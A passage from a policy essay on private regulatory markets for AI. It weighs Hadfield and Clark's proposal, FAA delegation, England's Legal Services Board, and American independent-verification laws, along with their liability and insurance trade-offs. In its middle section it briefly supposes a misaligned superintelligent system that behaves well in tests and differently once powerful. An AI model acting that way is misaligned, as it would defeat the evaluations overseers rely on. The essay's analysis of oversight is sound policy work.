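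The model also differs from the actual proposal in who pays the regulators. In Bova and colleagues' model the government does, whereas in Hadfield and Clark's proposal the regulated companies do, so the government would have no payment to take back. It could instead require a deposit from each regulator, impose fines, or collect the companies' fees and pass them on, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The difference matters because Bova and colleagues themselves expect companies to pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably. The model gives good reasons to prefer one kind of payment to another, but it cannot show that vigilant payments would stop a race to the bottom, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting them shop around, and it leaves out capture.

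Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government that regulates AI companies directly and detects unsafe conduct just as well. The government prevents more unsafe conduct, but it also slows companies down where the risks are too small to justify the delay. Private regulators do better on balance because they stop investing where they cannot change what companies do. Assuming equal detection favors the government, since Hadfield and Clark want private regulators largely because they expect government to be worse at detection. But Bova and colleagues find that overregulation hardly matters once the possible harm to the public is large enough, so the market's advantage in the model should shrink for the most dangerous systems.

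### When the first failure may be the catastrophe

A government can learn that a regulator missed something by waiting for harm or by testing the regulator's clients itself. It learns very little about the risk of catastrophe by waiting. Suppose each client of a lax regulator has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each client of a strict regulator a 0.1 per cent chance. If both regulators have five clients, the strict one has a 95 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten years, and the lax one still has a 60 per cent chance, even though its clients are ten times as dangerous.

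Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a related doubt in an early review of the proposal in *Alignment Newsletter*. He could see how the scheme might work for self-driving cars but was less sure about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If alignment is very hard and there is only one chance to get it right, regulators would need clear rules that guarantee, without any testing, that nobody builds a misaligned superintelligent system. If developers instead have many non-catastrophic failures, regulators can learn from them and write useful rules. Shah thought the second situation more likely, though he did not yet know what the rules should be.

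In a later comment, Shah distinguished two kinds of regulation. One requires direct evidence of safety, for example from crashing a car into a wall to see whether the airbags open. The other requires evidence that a company has thought about safety, such as five person-years of analysis by qualified people. He understood the proposal to rely mostly on direct evidence, which is especially hard to get when there is only one chance. Rules about safety analysis are possible either way. Shah also agreed with a reader that regulation could still help by slowing a race between developers.

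In Hadfield and Clark's bioweapon example, the expert group that would license red-teamers would use some of both, because the methods it judges can include direct tests. One outcome Hadfield suggests is that a model should not make it easier to develop a bioweapon than existing non-AI tools do. Evaluators could measure part of this without anyone building a weapon, by comparing people who have the model's help with people who don't. The group could also tighten its criteria as it learned.

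A misaligned superintelligent system would be much harder to test for, because it might behave well in tests and differently once it had more power. The group would then mostly have to judge the regulator's reasoning, and might not get a second chance to improve its criteria. Expert licensing is a reasonable answer if Shah's more hopeful expectation is right, and a weak one otherwise.

A public regulator would have the same difficulty, but it is worse in a regulatory market because regulators also compete on cost. If the government can check only that a regulator has done its analysis, regulators can win clients with cheaper analysis that looks the same on paper. Such checks easily become checks on paperwork, as when the FAA's auditors noticed the wrong company name on a form.

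### Five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies

Hadfield and Clark reply that a regulatory market would reduce the government's workload, because the government would have far fewer bodies to oversee. Hadfield adds that private regulators would be more transparent to the government than AI companies are, because it could require them to share data as a condition of their licence.

The FAA had already made a similar change. It delegated work to about 80 organisations, and under the new programme each company, rather than the FAA, had to review the people who did the work. The FAA still had too few staff in the right places, and one company was so large that overseeing it required an office of 40 people. The number of regulators a government oversees therefore doesn't show how much work oversight will take, because the government has to examine a sample of each regulator's approvals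 to know whether it is doing its job.

Sampling would still save a lot of work if there were 1,000 companies, but it would save almost none with six frontier developers and five regulators. The government would have nearly as many regulators to watch as developers, and would probably want to test every important model anyway. It would also need access to the models' internals. Hadfield points out that an auditor who can only send a model questions cannot tell how often real users ask something similar, or whether the developer changes the model afterwards. The same limits would apply to a government checking the auditor's work.

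Hadfield is still right that government need not invent the methods whose results it judges, and this would save substantial resources if inventing them is the expensive part. For frontier models, though, the case for private regulators has to rest on better technology, because using them saves little on oversight.

Hadfield and Clark also argue that fees from targets would cover at least some of the cost of regulation, making regulation less dependent on public budgets. But the manufacturers already paid the people who checked their aircraft. The shortage was at the FAA, and fees paid to private regulators would not have funded more FAA inspectors. A levy on regulators' licences might have done so, if the law reserved the money for oversight. Hadfield and Clark concede that oversight would still need robust public funding, and that the scheme "cannot eliminate the political budgeting challenge."

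They also concede that governments would need more technical experts of their own. Hadfield has separately proposed a national registry that could help. Developers would have to register their most advanced models and confidentially disclose each model's size, data, tests and known risks. The registry's staff would learn how the technology is changing and could form the core of a later regulator. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly stop a dangerous model's commercial use by suspending its registration. The staff would also have some basis for asking whether a private regulator's tests were any good, though registration alone would not show whether they were.

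Political will is the hardest of the three to supply. Hadfield and Clark write that their model cannot fix a lack of it, and they mention the fear that the United States will not restrain an industry in which it leads. They also worry that legislators will respond to an accident by dictating detailed rules and pushing the private regulators aside. Targets that expect this have less reason to cooperate with a private regulator.

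Hadfield argues that private regulators are probably no more vulnerable to capture than public ones and may be less so, because their income from fees and investors can pay for expertise that public budgets cannot. The FAA managers who overruled their staff illustrate the weakness she sees in public regulators. In a regulatory market, however, managers like these would decide whether a private regulator kept its licence. A large company could try to influence its private regulator, the agency overseeing that regulator, or both. The comparison favours private regulators only if the agency finds it easier to be strict with them than with the companies. This is possible, since a small testing firm has fewer lobbyists than Boeing, but neither the crashes nor the model of Bova and colleagues shows whether it is true.

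### A board for legal regulators

Clark and Hadfield suspect that a new, specialised body would oversee private regulators better than an existing agency such as the FAA. They cite as a favourable example the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales. It approves these regulators, can intervene in their work and controls the fees they charge. If a regulator seems likely to fall short of the objectives set by Parliament, the Board can seek to cancel its approval.

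Parliament created the Board because of concerns about capture. In 2001 the Office of Fair Trading had complained that lawyers ran their professions largely for their own benefit. The professions did not change their rules, and a second review in 2004 recommended the new system. Professional bodies then had to separate regulation from lobbying. The Law Society, for example, moved its regulatory work into a new Solicitors Regulation Authority. Boeing's internal unit lacked this independence, which a government imposed here on a powerful profession that had resisted reform.

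Early results for clients were encouraging. New business models and providers won about a third of the market within three to six years. Clark and Hadfield cite the Board's own 2015 research, which found that new types of provider were more innovative and had more satisfied customers. But innovation and investment still fell short of what the reformers had hoped, and dissatisfaction with the system continued.

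These gains came mostly from competition between legal service providers rather than between their regulators, since individual lawyers could rarely switch regulators. Firms could switch more easily, but they made up only about 10 per cent of the market when Clark and Hadfield wrote, and several of the bodies that could license them had started only after 2017.

The same obstacle weakens the Board's strongest threat, which is to cancel a regulator's approval. If it cancelled the Solicitors Regulation Authority's approval, solicitors could not easily move to another regulator, much as bond issuers could not easily do without the big rating agencies. The example shows that a government can set up a specialised overseer and force regulators to separate from the profession they regulate. But the Board has mostly overseen regulators that did not have to compete for clients, so its record is weak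 evidence on whether such a body could stop competing regulators from lowering their standards.

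## American AI verification laws and the question of who answers for failure

American legislators have begun to set up private overseers for AI, which their bills call independent verification organisations (IVOs). California and Connecticut passed laws in 2026, and a bipartisan bill is before Congress. As in Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a government body selects the private verifiers and can dismiss them. But verification is voluntary under the two state laws, so AI companies need an incentive to seek it, and the usual one is an advantage in court. If that advantage is large enough, a person harmed by a certified model may be unable to hold anyone responsible.

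### From a requirement to a reward

The idea of a legal reward owes much to Dean Ball, who wrote *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) while a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs. Under his plan, government authorises several private bodies to check frontier developers. Developers that choose to join must meet a "heightened standard of care" and in return get protection from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation over wrongful harm) when customers misuse their models. Other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, still apply in full.

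The California legislature removed this protection from SB 813 before passing the bill. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025) says that the bill, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, had the state attorney general designate private regulators for renewable three-year terms and shielded certified developers from tort liability. By the summer of 2026 the bill provided for a state standards commission instead, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which lists Fathom as the bill's sponsor and several technology trade associations as opponents. The final version has neither the commission nor the shield. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), reports that SB 813 failed. That is true of the version with the shield, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on 9 September 2026.

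The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. No developer has to hire one. An IVO may charge market rates to the companies it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state AI law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared a separate Californian regime.

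The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) creates a pilot that runs from July 2027 to June 2030. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check, what level of each risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the department then settles the scope and minimum standards in a written agreement. The state makes the final decision on acceptable risk, as Hadfield and Clark want, but it starts from a draft by the organisation that will apply the standards.

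The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the original proposal because it is compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees that day, and lists no later action. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs. A developer would have to retain one if, over three years, it had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer controls catastrophic risks well enough for its models' benefits to outweigh them.

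| Scheme | Who licenses the verifier | Must developers join? | Who chooses and pays the verifier | Effect in court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball's plan (proposal, 2025) | Government | No | Typically the developer | Protects developers from tort claims over customers' misuse |
| SB 813 (signed September 2026) | California's Government Operations Agency | No | The developer chooses and may pay | Court may weigh the audit |
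| Connecticut pilot (enacted 2026) | Department of Consumer Protection | No | The developer chooses; the act is silent on payment | Verification counts as evidence in some private lawsuits |
| FRONTIER Act (in committee) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Yes, the largest | The developer chooses and would normally pay | No protection for developers; broad immunity for IVOs |

Even the FRONTIER Act would create something closer to an auditor than to Hadfield and Clark's private regulator. An IVO could recommend corrections but could not order them or fine the developer. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that developers would still decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, but only after finding a present or impending catastrophic risk.

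ARI also objects that the bill would immediately stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic risk, while the verification market would take years to build. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws the bill targets. The California and Connecticut IVO schemes would probably survive, because they are voluntary and impose no obligations on developers.

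### When a certified model causes harm

Suppose a criminal uses a certified frontier model to write malware that disables a hospital chain's computers. Sixty patients die or are seriously injured, and the chain loses $200 million. The verifier had approved the model's safeguards without testing them against the well-known method the criminal used to get around them. Police never find the criminal, so only the developer, the verifier and the government are left who could answer for the harm.

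Ball's plan would leave an accountability gap in this case. The families would have little chance against the developer, because his protection covers exactly this kind of misuse. They could try to sue the verifier under ordinary negligence law, but they had no dealings with the verifier, and a small testing firm couldn't pay for sixty deaths and injuries anyway. The government could punish the verifier by withdrawing its authorisation, but that wouldn't compensate anyone.

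Ball could fairly answer that the families might have lost without his scheme too, since they would have had to prove that the developer was careless. His plan gives up an uncertain chance of compensation in return for better precautions. But the families are better off only if the verifier enforces the higher standard. Here the verifier never made the check, so they would have given up their claim against the developer without getting that protection.

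*What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, describes an Ohio bill that offers a smaller advantage. A developer that submits to verification by a licensed IVO gets a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care. The families could still win, but they would need evidence to overcome the presumption, and most of it would be in the developer's and verifier's files.

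In California the families could sue the developer, which could use the audit in its defence but might still lose. Connecticut does more to hold the developer accountable. There the developer could use its verification only if the approved scope covered this kind of harm, so a certificate for child safety would not help in a case about malware. It could not use the certificate at all against the attorney general or a state agency. It would also lose the advantage if it had acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a correction the verifier required. That last condition gives the developer a reason to act on the verifier's findings, even though the verifier can't impose a fine.

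The FRONTIER Act reverses Ball's arrangement. It gives the developer no protection, and it preserves state laws that apply to everyone, which should include ordinary negligence law. But it makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and the families would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Failing to try a well-known attack is careless but probably not wilful. Even if the misconduct were wilful, the hospital chain could not sue the IVO for its $200 million, because the exception does not cover financial loss.

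The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. On the most natural reading, the verifier would be immune if its mistake harmed sixty patients but not if it harmed forty. A plausible reason is that few small firms would enter a market in which one disaster could bankrupt them. Congress could address that concern by capping damages instead, which would still leave the verifier something to lose. As the bill stands, the immunity resembles the legal protection that rating agencies had before 2008.

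The verifier would still risk its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models the IVO verified fail to meet the standard, unless the IVO had reported the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. This rule is well designed because a verifier protects itself by reporting problems in writing. But the verifier faces almost no other penalty. The bill prohibits IVOs from knowingly making false statements, but the fines in the same section, up to $1 million a day, apply only to developers.

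American courts are reluctant to make the government pay for poor oversight. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected claims that federal officials had been negligent in certifying a Boeing 707, because the agency was entitled to decide, as a matter of policy, how closely to check manufacturers. Voters and Congress can hold an agency to account, but doing so doesn't compensate victims.

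In each of these schemes, at least one private party can still be sued in theory. A law that combined Ball's protection for developers with the FRONTIER Act's immunity for verifiers would leave the widest gap in liability. None of these schemes combines the two, but a legislature could do so as a compromise, since developers want protection before they volunteer and verifiers want immunity before they take on dangerous work.

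### Who should hire the referee

LawAI's main objection is to how verifiers would be hired, before anything goes wrong. In all these schemes, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, as bond issuers and Gujarat's factories did. The objection also applies to Hadfield and Clark's original design. California's ban on fees that depend on the result removes only the crudest form of this conflict of interest, because a strict verifier may still lose the next contract.

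Even a nonprofit can depend on the company it examines. When METR investigated an incident at OpenAI in 2026, it relied on about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI. This does not show that METR went easy on OpenAI, and any investigator will need some cooperation from the company. But an investigator that cannot pay for its own work can investigate only as much as the company will support. The FRONTIER Act would make IVOs report their funding sources and would guarantee them access to a developer's records, staff and systems, but neither rule would give them an independent budget.

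LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that approved a dangerous model would have to pay when the model caused harm. Developers could still shop around for the cheapest policy, but an insurer that won clients by ignoring risks would lose money on them. Insurance would also help with the hospital case, because a victim's right to sue is worth little if the developer can't pay.

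The incentive weakens for the largest disasters, because an insurer's loss stops at the limit of the policy. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, and the policy covers $1 billion. A safety measure that halved the risk for $20 million a year would save the public $250 million a year on average but the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer has no reason to insist on it. Insurers also have hardly any past AI catastrophes to base prices on. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable. A shield like Ball's would undercut compulsory insurance, since an insurer has no reason to guard against harm that its client can't be sued for.

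Insurance would keep most of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, including competition to find cheaper ways of reducing risk, but the government would no longer choose the outcomes. Insurers care about harm that leads to successful claims, which leaves out much of what a legislature might want from AI, such as public confidence or fair treatment of people who never sue. Insurance could work better alongside IVOs than in place of them. If insurers hired the verifiers, or gave discounts only for verification they trusted, verifiers would have customers who lose money when a check is too lenient.

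The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearing house as another alternative. If it only pooled developers' fees, developers could still favour lenient verifiers, but if it also assigned the verifiers, as the researchers did in Gujarat, verifiers would no longer compete for clients. They could still compete to be on its list, and it could give more work to those whose findings held up when rechecked. But someone would have to set the fees, and verifiers would no longer win business by using cheaper or faster methods unless the clearing house rewarded them for it.

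For frontier models that seems a small loss, because with so few developers there would be little competition for clients anyway, and the gain in independence would be large. In a field such as AI for hiring, where hundreds of companies might need a verifier, more competition would be lost and insurance looks more attractive.

### The price of keeping it voluntary

Ball anticipated concerns about a race to the bottom. His private bodies would need the government's authorisation and operate under its oversight, and his plan includes further safeguards against lax regulators. This is broadly the same defence as Hadfield and Clark's licence, so it depends just as much on the government noticing poor work.

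A voluntary scheme also limits how strict verifiers can be, because a developer that finds them all too strict can go without one. How strict they can be depends on the legal reward for joining. California offers developers little protection in court, so its IVOs cannot ask much of them before they leave. Ball's proposal would offer far more, which would let verifiers be stricter, but victims would lose legal claims. A compulsory scheme avoids this trade-off because developers have to join whether or not the law rewards them.

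The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports Ball's general approach but doubts that any reward for joining would persuade a company that believed it was about to release a world-changing system. Such a company might not care about lawsuits years later and could opt out. Leicht thinks these cases are rare but include many of the ways AI could go badly wrong. He also objects that Ball's plan depends on developers continuing to fear liability. If legislators fixed a bad liability law, developers would have less reason to join, so the plan discourages reform and leaves companies in other new industries exposed to the bad law.

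Both objections apply only to voluntary schemes. Hadfield and Clark's original proposal is compulsory, so it doesn't need liability protection to attract developers. The accountability gap in the hospital case also results from protections that legislators or Ball added. Under the original proposal, a developer's good standing with the government need not prevent a victim from suing.

Leicht's other concerns also apply to compulsory schemes. If private bodies handle everyday AI regulation, government may lose the expertise it would need in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this by letting the Under Secretary order a fresh assessment to check a verifier's findings. A second verifier could carry out that assessment, providing the independent comparison that Hadfield and Clark's scheme lacks. Leicht also expects developers to claim that their most advanced models are too sensitive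 for private inspectors. If government agreed, the most dangerous models would escape the scheme, but if it required costly security from every verifier, few new ones could enter the market.

Hadfield and Freedman concede much to the critics. They think only government can make the value judgments behind regulation, set minimum requirements that bind everyone, decide who is liable for harm, and grant or withdraw a verifier's licence. They write that industry self-regulation can make companies look accountable without making them so, and can weaken support for binding rules. This is a strong case against leaving AI to private bodies alone. It also counts against the voluntary state schemes that Fathom promotes, because the Connecticut pilot sets no minimum requirements for developers that stay out of it. Hadfield nonetheless praised the pilot in a Fathom press release as a working version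 of independent verification. The pilot may deserve that praise as an experiment. The state must evaluate it by the end of 2028, and industry participation is one of the suggested measures.

Hadfield and Clark also concede in their 2026 article that new intermediaries may make regulation more opaque. The American laws would add to this opacity by limiting disclosure. Californian IVOs will send the state an annual report on their methods and funding, but they may remove trade secrets and security details. The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish each assessment with similar redactions, and officials who thought a redaction went too far could ask for a review. But the Act would exempt the government's copies from freedom of information requests. The families in the hospital case would probably have to sue the developer to find out what its verifier had failed to test.
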